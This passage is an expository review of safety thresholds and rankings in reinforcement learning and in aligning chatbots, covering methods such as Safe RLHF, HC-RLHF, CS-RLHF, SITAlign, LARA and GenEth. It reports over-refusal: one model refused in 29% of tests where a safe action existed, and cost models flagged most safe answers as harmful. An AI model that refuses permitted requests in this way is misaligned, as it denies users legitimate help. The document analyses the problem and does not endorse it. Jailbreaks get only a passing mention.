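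Tercan and Prabhu tried this on two mazes of the kinds that defeat the older method. When avoiding penalties came first, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test games. When reaching the goal came first, 4 of 10 did. In another task, the agent had to find a particular fruit on a branching tree by its content of six nutrients. It failed with the older method and with Δ = 0, but could find the fruit with a well-chosen Δ. This is progress, but a method that fails in 6 of 10 runs on a small maze is not ready to be relied on for safety. Tercan and Prabhu expect more stable learning algorithms to do better.

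### Rankings without levels

Many of these difficulties disappear if designers drop the thresholds and keep the ranking. The machine then does as well as it can on the first value, and uses the second only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. If safety ranks first, designers don't need to know beforehand how much safety is attainable, which they would need to know to set a threshold. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that several learning methods find such policies.

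The proof for methods based on estimates, such as Q-learning, requires a tolerance for near-ties that is smaller than any real difference between two actions, and designers usually can't know how small that is. For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss on the first value is eventually at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 can lead to a loss of up to 10 over a whole course of action.

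Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain why strict rankings are easier. Under a principle called independence, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still do so when a coin toss may replace either gamble with the same third one. Strict rankings satisfy this principle, but limits on expected totals don't, as the choice between B and C showed. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with discounting, a strict ranking always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness and is best from every starting state. A policy that maximizes reward within a limit may have to be random, as with the car that speeds with probability 0.3, and may be best from only one starting state.

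The drawback of a strict ranking is that even a tiny reduction in risk justifies any sacrifice of the lower values, as in the case of the two skiers. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict rankings suit only values that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

A ranking can also be written in words, without numbers. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm. Such laws specify which value takes priority in a conflict, but not how small a risk of harm can be and still count as a conflict.

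### Asking the user

A machine that can't meet its thresholds can also hand the decision to a person. Chaput's thesis chapter, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, describes agents that do this while managing energy use in a simulated neighborhood. They try to serve four values, including well-being, affordability and environmental sustainability. Chaput objects to combining an action's scores on these values into one number, because scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 1 and 0, and the user never learns there was a choice to make.

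The agents start with a training phase in which they only explore. Five versions learn side by side. One weights the values equally, and each of the others gives 90% of the weight to a single value. Together they find actions that a single set of weights would miss. The agents always try the least-used actions next, so that later comparisons are fair.

The resulting scores are hard to interpret because they grow with the length of training. Chaput therefore divides each score by the score the action would have if it had earned the maximum reward at every step. A score of 6 is good if the maximum is 7, but not if it is 11. Each user then sets a threshold for each value as a percentage of this maximum, such as 80% for well-being and 75% for affordability.

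Chaput first defined a dilemma as a situation with more than one action on the Pareto front, but this made every situation a dilemma. For example, an action that scores 0.9 on all four values does not dominate one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the rest, so both can be on the front. In the final definition, a situation is a dilemma if no action on the front meets all the user's thresholds. If any actions do, the agent picks the one with the highest total score. Otherwise it asks the user, who chooses an action and defines a context, such as a range of hours and comfort levels, in which the agent should make the same choice again.

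Chaput tested the agent with himself as its only user. In 10,000 steps it asked him 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. Removing actions that differed by less than 3% on every setting cut the number of choices per question from 8–25 to 2–6.

Every one of the 10,000 steps was a dilemma, because Chaput had set his thresholds too high. The test shows that contexts can greatly reduce the number of questions, but not how well the thresholds separate easy cases from hard ones, since no action ever met them. It also shows that such numbers are hard to choose, even for the person who designed the system. Some values, particularly sustainability, were harder to satisfy than others, so a user who sets the same percentage for all of them may rule out every action. Chaput suggests telling users what the agent can achieve, but worries that they would then settle for that.

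He argues that it is safer to set the thresholds too high than too low, because an agent that asks too often is better than one that settles conflicts the user would have wanted to decide. This is an advantage over the thresholded lexicographic rule, which drops the lower values without asking anyone when a level is unreachable. But a user who is tired of questions can mark out very broad contexts, and one of Chaput's early answers covered about 800 later situations. Dilemmas can also arise when the user is unavailable, so he suggests a default, such as the action with the highest average score, until the user has time to answer.

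Chaput would also like users to be able to set alternative thresholds, which a single list of thresholds cannot express. For example, someone might accept either 80% on the first value and 75% on the second, or 60% on the first and 90% on the third.

### Aiming for a range

The agents described so far still maximize something once the thresholds are met, whether it is usefulness, reward or a total score. That can bring back the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described, in which a machine pushes its score up at the expense of whatever the designers forgot to measure. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design agents whose goal has no quantity to maximize. The user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, and the agent's task is to end up inside it. An order for ten pieces of fruit at no more than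 one euro each, for example, becomes

o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, c ≤ 10,

where o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the cost in euros. Eleven pieces are as wrong as nine.

The agent first works out which expected totals it could still reach from each state. Before each action, it gives every candidate action its own target and chooses the action probabilities so that the average of these targets stays inside the current target. After the action, it sets a suitable target for the state it has reached.

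Suppose there is one measure with a target of 5 to 6, and the agent prefers an action after which it can reach only totals from 7 to 10. It can take that action half the time if it otherwise takes one after which it can reach totals from 0 to 4. The new targets are then 7 to 8 after the first action and 3 to 4 after the second, which average to 5 to 6. With narrower targets of exactly 7 and exactly 4, it could take the preferred action two-thirds of the time, since ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 4 = 6, but it would have less freedom later.

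Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any target that is feasible at the start. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of its world, that the world has finitely many states, and that the world never returns to a state it has left. The calculation at each step stays manageable as the number of measures grows, but the researchers could estimate the preparation time only from simulations.

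Because many policies meet the target, the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. It can prefer actions that people usually take, or ones that avoid states from which a malfunction could cause chaos. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these criteria too, and suggest choosing actions at random with probabilities weighted by the criteria.

Like a tolerance, the guarantee covers only averages, so designers who care about each delivery of fruit would also have to require low variance. They can also turn events into measures that are 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This lets them require, for example, at least a 90% chance of noticing a fall and at most a 1% chance of too much video. A range also has to exclude harmful extremes, so someone has to decide at what point more of a good thing becomes harmful.

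### Levels that adapt

Setting a target range or a fixed threshold doesn't determine what to do when it can't be met. Simon proposed lowering the level and searching again, which doesn't suit safety. The economist Reinhard Selten developed Simon's idea into a theory of how people adjust several aspiration levels, one step at a time. In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) build this theory into Bartleby-1.2, a small language model that decides which actions other software may take on a computer system. They add a floor for each goal that its level can never fall below.

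The model scores each proposed action from 0 to 4 on four goals. The operator supplies a current level and a floor for each goal, an order of urgency, and the goal to give way on first. There are then four possibilities:

- If an action meets every level with room to spare, the level of the most urgent goal rises by one.
- If an action meets every level but leaves no room, the levels stay where they are, and the order of urgency breaks any ties.
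- If no action meets every level, the level of the goal chosen to give way falls by one, but never below its floor.
- If every action falls below some floor, the model refuses them all.

Hegelich and colleagues give the example of a compromised server. Fixing it immediately scores 4 for speed of recovery and 1 for security, while isolating it first scores 2 for speed and 4 for security. Suppose both levels are 3, the floors are 1 for speed and 2 for security, and the level for speed is lowered first. Neither action meets both levels, so the level for speed falls to 2, and isolating the server passes. If the floor for speed were 3, each action would fall below one of the floors, and the model would reject both, so whoever proposed them would have to propose something else. Splitting each threshold into an adjustable level and a fixed floor gives designers Simon's flexibility without letting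 safety erode gradually.

The part of the model that scores the actions is never given the levels, floors or priorities, so changing them can't change its estimate of how secure an action is. Hegelich and colleagues compared Bartleby-1.2 with the same language model given the levels and floors in its prompt. Bartleby-1.2 was right in 83% of 352 security tests, against 78% for the prompted model. On a separate set of 200 cases, Bartleby-1.2 did slightly worse than the prompted model, with 81.5% against 85.5%. It had scored only 51.5% on those cases before the researchers corrected a mix-up in the order of the goals.

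Its main strength was refusing when every proposal was unacceptable, which it did in all 80 such tests. A version that had to choose a proposal never refused. But it was also too cautious, refusing in 29% of the tests that included a safe action. When only the floors changed, it responded correctly in all 30 pairs of cases in one set but in only 24 of 48 in the other. The floors are strict, but the model compares them with its own estimates, so an action it scores too generously can still pass.

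## Setting thresholds for language models

Bartleby-1.2 checks proposals after other software has made them. Developers can also use a threshold while training a language model, so that it learns to write acceptable answers. They often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, each rater has to decide which matters more. For example, when a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful.

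### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked raters about helpfulness and harm separately. The raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. A reward model learned a helpfulness score R from one set of rankings, and a cost model learned a harm score C from the other. The original goal was to

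maximize the average of R(x, y) subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0

for every prompt x and every answer y that the chatbot might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximize the average of R(x, y) subject to (average of C(x, y)) ≤ τ,

where τ is the threshold. Svegliato and colleagues' planner uses the same mathematics, with a car journey in place of an answer.

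Training enforces the limit through a multiplier λ, the weight on harm. Each step adjusts the chatbot to increase R − λC, and then adjusts λ according to

ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α λ (average cost − τ),

where α controls the speed. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. It goes on rising while the average cost is too high, and falls once the cost drops below the limit. Training therefore uses a weighted sum at every step, but the developers choose the limit and the procedure finds the weight.

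For comparison, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one score but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adjustable multiplier. Some value in between might have matched it.

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and ran the whole process three times. The share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final chatbot more helpful. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Each later round also added new labels and prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the stricter limit.

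### What a cost of zero means

Scores learned from comparisons have no true zero, so they can't show where harm begins. To place the zero, crowdworkers also labeled each answer safe or harmful. The cost model's training includes a penalty for each labeled answer,

−log σ(s·C), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The penalty is smaller when harmful answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. If the cost model learned from these labels alone, σ(C) would be its estimate of the probability that a crowdworker would call the answer harmful. That probability is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at −3. The comparisons also affect the scores, so these percentages are only rough.

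The meaning of a zero limit therefore depends on what the labelers counted as harm. Under their instructions, an answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. These include terrorism and child abuse, but also adult content, unethical behavior without violence, and "controversial topics, politics". An even-handed answer about abortion law could fall on the harmful side of zero, but would probably fall on the safe side if the list left out politics.

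The labelers also had limited freedom to disagree with the researchers. Dai and colleagues started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test. They then checked at least a tenth of each batch of labels and required 90% agreement again. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also means the zero largely reflects one team's view of harm.

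### One hundred answers

Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 100 prompts, and the cost model scores every answer correctly.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs | 100 answers at −1 | 95 answers at −4, five at +8 |
| Harmful answers | 0 | 5 |
| Average cost | −1 | −3.4 |
| Average limit of 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Average limit of −3 | Fails | Passes |
| Limit of 0 on each answer | Passes | Fails |

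Chatbot B's very safe answers offset its five harmful ones in the average. If developers notice the harmful answers and tighten the average limit from 0 to −3, they reject the chatbot that never gave a harmful answer and keep the one that gave five. Dai and colleagues describe the limit as a way to control the probability of harmful answers, but it does so only indirectly, because very different sets of answers can have the same average.

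Developers who care about that probability could limit it directly, for example by allowing at most one answer in 100 to have a cost above zero. Chatbot A would pass and chatbot B would fail. Like the probability threshold in the monitoring example, this limit treats a slightly harmful answer and a deadly one alike. A limit on each answer is stricter still, but the chatbot needs a way to withhold or replace an answer that fails.

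### A limit with stated confidence

Developers can measure average cost only on a sample of prompts, and the true average may be higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for this uncertainty. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the chatbot under the condition

m + K·s ≤ τ,

where m is the average cost in the sample, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and K is larger when the developers want more confidence or have fewer prompts. The finished chatbot then takes a test on n prompts that played no part in training. It passes if

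m + t·s/√n ≤ τ,

where t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. If it fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" in place of a chatbot, and the developers might keep their old one.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost on the test prompts is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. The chatbot passes with 4,000 prompts, where the margin is about 0.1, but fails with 100, where the margin is about 0.64.

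At 90% confidence, the method should return a chatbot over the limit in at most 10% of runs. Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and no chatbot exceeded the limit. That is reassuring, but 30 runs are barely enough, since 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Every chatbot also passed its test, so the runs never showed the method rejecting one.

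They also tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once each, on a model with 3 billion parameters. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the limits of −9 and −12. The margin didn't seem to make the chatbot less helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29.

HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons and drops the penalty based on safe and harmful labels, so nothing ties a cost of 0 or −12 to what people consider harmful. Developers can be confident that the average cost is below the limit without knowing how harmful an answer at the limit would be. They could fix this by restoring the labels or by asking people to judge answers with costs close to the limit.

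### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed one. Their method, CS-RLHF, trains the chatbot to

maximize (average of R) − λ × max(average of C − τ, 0).

The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit, so the chatbot gains nothing by becoming safer. Above the limit, a large enough λ makes the penalty for any real violation outweigh the gain in reward. For example, if R is always between 0 and 10 and λ is 100, exceeding the limit by more than 0.1 brings a penalty of over 10 points, which no gain in helpfulness could offset. In general, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the highest possible reward divided by ε. Despite the word "certifiable", this guarantee covers only the average, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge.

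The researchers chose λ by trial and error. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards) still scored as unsafe. When λ was fixed at 30, every answer scored as safe, but the chatbot became much less helpful, even where a useful answer would have been harmless. Fixing λ makes training simpler, but developers then have to choose both the limit and the penalty.

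CS-RLHF also has a different cost model, which scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). It learned from 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons between answers. The labelers had to mark an answer unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. On this scale, a limit of 0.5 on the average score would be very lenient, because a chatbot could meet it if half its answers scored 0.05 and half scored 0.95.

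To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained four chatbots and had people judge their answers.

| Cost model | Training rule | Safe | Safe and helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

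Changing the cost model alone helped more than changing the training rule alone, and changing both helped far more than either. The team built the prompt collection itself, partly to expose the weaknesses of older cost models, so the gap may be smaller on other prompts. In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, human judges gave CS-RLHF a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counting as half.

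CS-RLHF can also apply the limit to each answer. The chatbot writes ten answers to a prompt and gives the user the one with the highest value of R − λ × max(C − τ, 0). If at least one of the ten meets the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen answer can't exceed the limit by more than ε. If none meets it, the rule still picks one, so designers would have to add a refusal. In a test on 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful. The same procedure with Safe RLHF produced 49 safe answers, 44 of them also helpful.

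### Thresholds while the model answers

Developers can choose among a chatbot's finished answers without retraining it, or they can intervene while it is still writing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes SITAlign, a method that applies thresholds at every token (a word or part of a word). SITAlign is inspired by Simon's satisficing, but it still maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and sets thresholds only on the others.

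Before each token, SITAlign considers several candidates, has a model finish the answer from each one and scores the results. This gives an estimate Q_i of the final score on value i. The method then looks for token probabilities that

maximize the average of Q_1 subject to (average of Q_i) ≥ β_i for every other value i,

with a deduction for departing too far from the original model. Each β_i is a threshold. Solving this exactly at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximate formula for the multipliers. Even an exact solution would limit only the average over possible next tokens, so a finished answer could still miss a threshold.

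In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, the researchers looked for a harmlessness threshold by having a 7-billion-parameter model answer test prompts and scoring the answers with a reward model. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 classified over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless, which suggested −12 as the threshold. The paper describes choosing a threshold this way as not particularly hard. The arithmetic is easy, but someone still has to decide whether 90% is enough and whether to trust GPT-4's classification.

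One measure of helpfulness is how often GPT-4 rates a method's answers at least as helpful as the alternative. On this measure, SITAlign beat the leading method based on weighted objectives by 22.3% with a threshold on harmlessness and by about 10% with a threshold on humor.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, return to choosing among whole answers and use Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. Their method, LARA, calculates one multiplier, λ, in advance. The chatbot writes several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and a program searches for the λ at which the expected cost equals the limit. This λ is the limit's shadow price. The search is quick because expected cost never rises as λ rises, so the program can halve the remaining range at each step. To answer a user, the chatbot then writes several answers and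 gives the one with the highest R − λC.

Suppose each answer's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. One answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0, the first scores higher, by 5 to 3. With λ at 0.6, the second scores higher, by 3.6 to 2.6. The choice changes at λ = 0.4.

The calculated multiplier for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.6. On 1,024 test prompts, a multiplier of 0 led to very harmful answers, while 2.0 made the answers less helpful and hardly any safer. Separate reward and cost models rated the answers. Safe RLHF, which does retrain the chatbot, still had the best balance of helpfulness and safety. The calculation covers only complete answers, so a developer who uses the same multiplier token by token can't rely on the chatbot meeting the limit.

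The three multipliers made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers. Chittepu and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o-mini confuses helpfulness with harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the multiplier mostly changed features of the answers that affect only cost models' scores. Human ratings could help settle the question.

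### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods limit a cost model's score, which is as subject to problems of construct validity as any other measure. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asked how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer was that this can't be done without a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this answer as unsafe, apparently because it was about picking locks.

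They then tested the same cost model on 1,000 labeled answers from Safe RLHF's own data. It identified all 534 harmful answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, so only 58% of its classifications were correct. This is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' tests, in which their cost models classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons. When raters compare two safe answers, the slightly less safe one gets a higher cost, and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. Five answers to a prompt have five labels but can form ten pairs. In a simple calculation with these numbers, the comparisons outweigh the labels and raise a safe answer's cost just above zero.

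The effect of such errors depends on the rule. If the limit applies to the average, false alarms raise the measured cost, so training puts too much weight on avoiding harm and the chatbot becomes too cautious. A limit of zero on each answer would block nine out of ten safe answers if the cost model were as inaccurate as in Pandit and colleagues' test. Developers might then loosen the limit to make the chatbot usable, and let more harmful answers through.

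Missed harms are harder to notice because the scores look fine. CS-RLHF's cost model approved 898 of 1,000 answers from its own chatbot, and human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. The risk can grow when a chatbot writes more candidate answers. When trained on the same data as Safe RLHF's cost model, CS-RLHF's missed only 8 of the 534 harmful answers, or 1.5%. At that rate, if the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful answer gets through is 14% when a chatbot writes ten of them and 78% when it writes 100. Misses on answers to the same prompt probably aren't independent, so the true figures may be lower, but a search for the best score will tend to find the cost model's mistakes.

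HC-RLHF's confidence margin allows for an unlucky sample of prompts, but not for a cost model that misjudges harm. The margin also holds only if users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which people looking for weaknesses won't do. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose training against the worst of a set of possible scoring functions, but their experiment on a very small language model shows only that the training converges. A simpler precaution is to have people label a fresh sample of the chatbot's answers after training, including some that the cost model scores as clearly safe.

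### Letting users move the limits

Acceptable thresholds can vary widely between users and tasks, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* gives this as a reason to apply them while the model answers. A crime writer may want franker answers than a school does. With SITAlign, a developer could give each a different threshold without retraining. LARA would need only a new search for the multiplier, whereas HC-RLHF would need new training and a new test for each threshold. None of the experiments with these methods let users set a threshold, so there is no evidence yet of how well users would choose.

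A cost of −3 means nothing to most people, so a developer could instead show users a few answers from just above and just below each possible limit. A limit on the average cost would still be a strange thing to offer, because a user who gets a terrible answer isn't helped by other people's good ones.

Safe RLHF's single cost score also combines all 14 kinds of harm. The crime writer who relaxes the limit to get more realistic violence would also relax it for self-harm and financial crime. Separate scores with separate thresholds would avoid this, and SITAlign's constraints allow for them. But each score would need its own data and its own zero point.

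The case for user control is also much stronger for some values than for others. If someone wants a funnier or longer answer, nobody else has much reason to object. A limit on instructions for money laundering protects people who aren't part of the conversation, and the users most eager to relax it are the ones it is meant to stop. A chatbot usually can't check whether someone who asks about poisons is a novelist, which supports Pandit and colleagues' rule of ignoring the user's purpose. But that rule denies real novelists and toxicologists some answers they could use safely.

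A reasonable compromise is to split each threshold into an adjustable level and a fixed floor, as Bartleby-1.2 does. Users could make any limit stricter, and where the main risk is to themselves, they could also relax it as far as the floor. For harms to other people, the developer would keep the floor close to the default. The floor should apply to each answer, because an average limit could allow one user's harmless questions to offset another's dangerous one.

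## Learning thresholds from ethicists' verdicts on cases

Developers who can't say where a floor should be may still know what a machine should do in a particular case. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program of the same name that infers thresholds from such verdicts. An ethicist, here a philosopher who specializes in ethics, enters one case at a time and specifies which of two actions is better. After each case, the program looks for levels that reproduce every verdict so far.

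The main example is a car that can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. Five duties bear on whether it should: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The ethicist gives each action a small integer for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

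In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Leaving the driver in control scores 1 for autonomy and taking over scores −1, while the other scores are the same for both actions. A duty differential is the better action's score minus the worse action's, so the differential for autonomy is 2. The table gives the differentials for all six cases.

| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
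| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Driver changes lanes to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take over | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take over | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
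| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and isn't braking | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A positive number in the last column means that the better action prevents more harm.

GenEth's thresholds are lower bounds on these differentials. A principle consists of several alternative sets of bounds, and one action passes against another if its differentials meet every bound in at least one set. If only one action passes, it is the better one. If both pass, they tie, and if neither does, the principle leaves the choice undecided.

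### How the bounds change

For each case, the program also creates the mirror image, with the two actions exchanged, as an example that must fail. It starts with every bound at its lowest possible value, so that everything passes, and raises the bounds until all the mirror images fail. If a real case then fails too, the program starts another set of bounds that lets that case pass.

After case 1, the differential for autonomy can range from −2 to 2. It is 2 in the case and −2 in its mirror image, so raising the lower bound by one step is enough to exclude the mirror image, and the first principle is "autonomy ≥ −1".

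Case 2 breaks it. Taking over is now the better action, but it has −2 for autonomy and fails. The program adds a bound to the first set and creates a second set:

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1.

Case 3 introduces the duties about speed and harm but already fits, so the bounds stay the same. Case 4 doesn't fit, and the program changes the principle to

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3) or lane ≥ 1 or collision ≥ 1.

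After all six cases there are five sets. An action passes against another if at least one of these is true:

- It is at least 1 point better at staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better at preventing collisions.
- It is at least 1 point better at preventing harm.
- It is at least 1 point better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

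Under the fourth set of bounds, the car stops a speeding driver unless stopping could lead to a death, so the driver in case 3 can go on to the hospital. Anderson and Anderson value this kind of readability. The car can explain a decision by citing the set of bounds that determined it and the case that led the program to create that set.

### What the cases leave open

The six verdicts are compatible with many other principles. After case 1, a bound of −1, 0, 1 or 2 on autonomy would have fitted equally well. Suppose the car could also sound a warning, which scores 0 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores 1. The differential is then 1 for leaving the driver alone and −1 for the warning. With a bound of −1, both actions pass and they tie. With a bound of 0 or 1, leaving the driver alone is better, and with a bound of 2 neither passes. The ethicist never expressed a view on the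 bound, and the program settles on −1 because it raises bounds only as far as it must.

Such choices can determine whether the car hits someone. In case 4, taking over was slightly better at preventing a collision and much better at preventing harm. The program could have used either difference to cover the case, and it used the collision. If the ethicist had stopped after case 4, the car would have left the driver in control in case 6 and hit the person. As the ethicist scored case 6, taking over prevents no collision, and leaving the driver in control is only 2 points worse on harm, which the bound of −3 permits. The bounds "harm ≥ 1" and "harm ≥ −1" in the same two places would also have fitted the first four cases, and would have saved the person.

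Case 6 fixed that problem, but the final principle has others. Suppose the driver is about to hit an empty parked car and nobody is in danger. Taking over passes because it is better at preventing collisions. Leaving the driver in control also passes, under the fifth set, which has no bound on collisions. The two actions therefore tie, although the principle was meant to cover situations that include a driver about to hit an object.

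Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, acknowledge the general problem in an earlier system for medical decisions. They note that other sets of bounds would fit their cases, that their program restricts as few duties as it can, and that some of the space it covers is speculative. They propose to keep testing the principle on new cases and revise it when one doesn't fit. GenEth helps by suggesting what kind of case to enter next. The most useful case is one on which the remaining candidates differ, such as the warning, since any verdict on it would rule out some of them.

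### The test with five ethicists

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson wrote 28 questions about four kinds of decision: reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider a treatment they have refused, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's, and on each question a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system.

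One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 instances (85%), with individual rates ranging from 75% to 89%.

About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. GenEth fits its principles to the verdicts on those cases, so agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the verdicts. Only the other 40% can show whether the program filled the gaps between the training cases well, and just two of those questions were about driving. One repeated the hay bale case without the vehicle behind, and the other asked about a driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit.

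The second question shows how little a test like this can establish about the value of a bound. If mild speeding scores 1 point each way, as speeding did in case 3, taking over is 2 points better on speed and 2 worse on autonomy, and the final principle makes the car take over. If the speed bound were 3 instead of 1 in the fourth set, and −3 instead of −1 in the fifth, all six training verdicts would stay the same, but the car would leave the mild speeder alone. An answer to the question would rule out one of these two principles, but it couldn't distinguish the other from the many principles that give the same answer.

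Anderson and Anderson expect better results if they reword the questions to bring out the ethically relevant features more clearly. Rewording could remove misunderstandings, but it could also lead the ethicists to the features that the system already uses, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

### Could weights do the same job?

The driving cases don't support one of Anderson and Anderson's stated reasons for choosing sets of bounds, that weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. With weights of 1 for collisions, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed and 2 for harm, the weighted sums of the differentials in the six cases are 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2. All are positive, so this weighting picks the better action in every case.

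The weighted sum also decides some cases that the bounds don't. Suppose the car can avoid a pedestrian only by taking over and swerving out of its lane, which is 2 points worse on lane, 2 worse on autonomy and 4 better on harm. Under the learned principle, both actions pass, swerving because it prevents harm and not swerving because it keeps the car in its lane. The weighted sum for swerving is −4 − 2 + 8 = 2, so the car swerves. But the cases don't determine the weights either. A weight of 10 for lane also fits all six verdicts, and would keep the car in its lane. The tie under the bounds at least indicates that the ethicists have more to settle.

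GenEth's claim about weights relies on a proof from the earlier medical work. The system in that work advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues trained it on four cases.

| Refusal | Better response | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
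| B. Drug that would ease some symptoms, because of false rumors | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| C. Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because the patient denies having cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| D. Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

These cases are enough for a short proof. Let h, g and a be the weights on preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Case C requires 2h + 2g > 2a, and doubling this gives

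4h + 4g > 4a.

Case A requires

3a > 4h + 4g.

Together these give 3a > 4a, so a must be negative, which would mean that respecting autonomy counts against an action. But case B requires g < a and case D requires g > a/2, and no g satisfies both when a is negative. So no weights reproduce the four verdicts.

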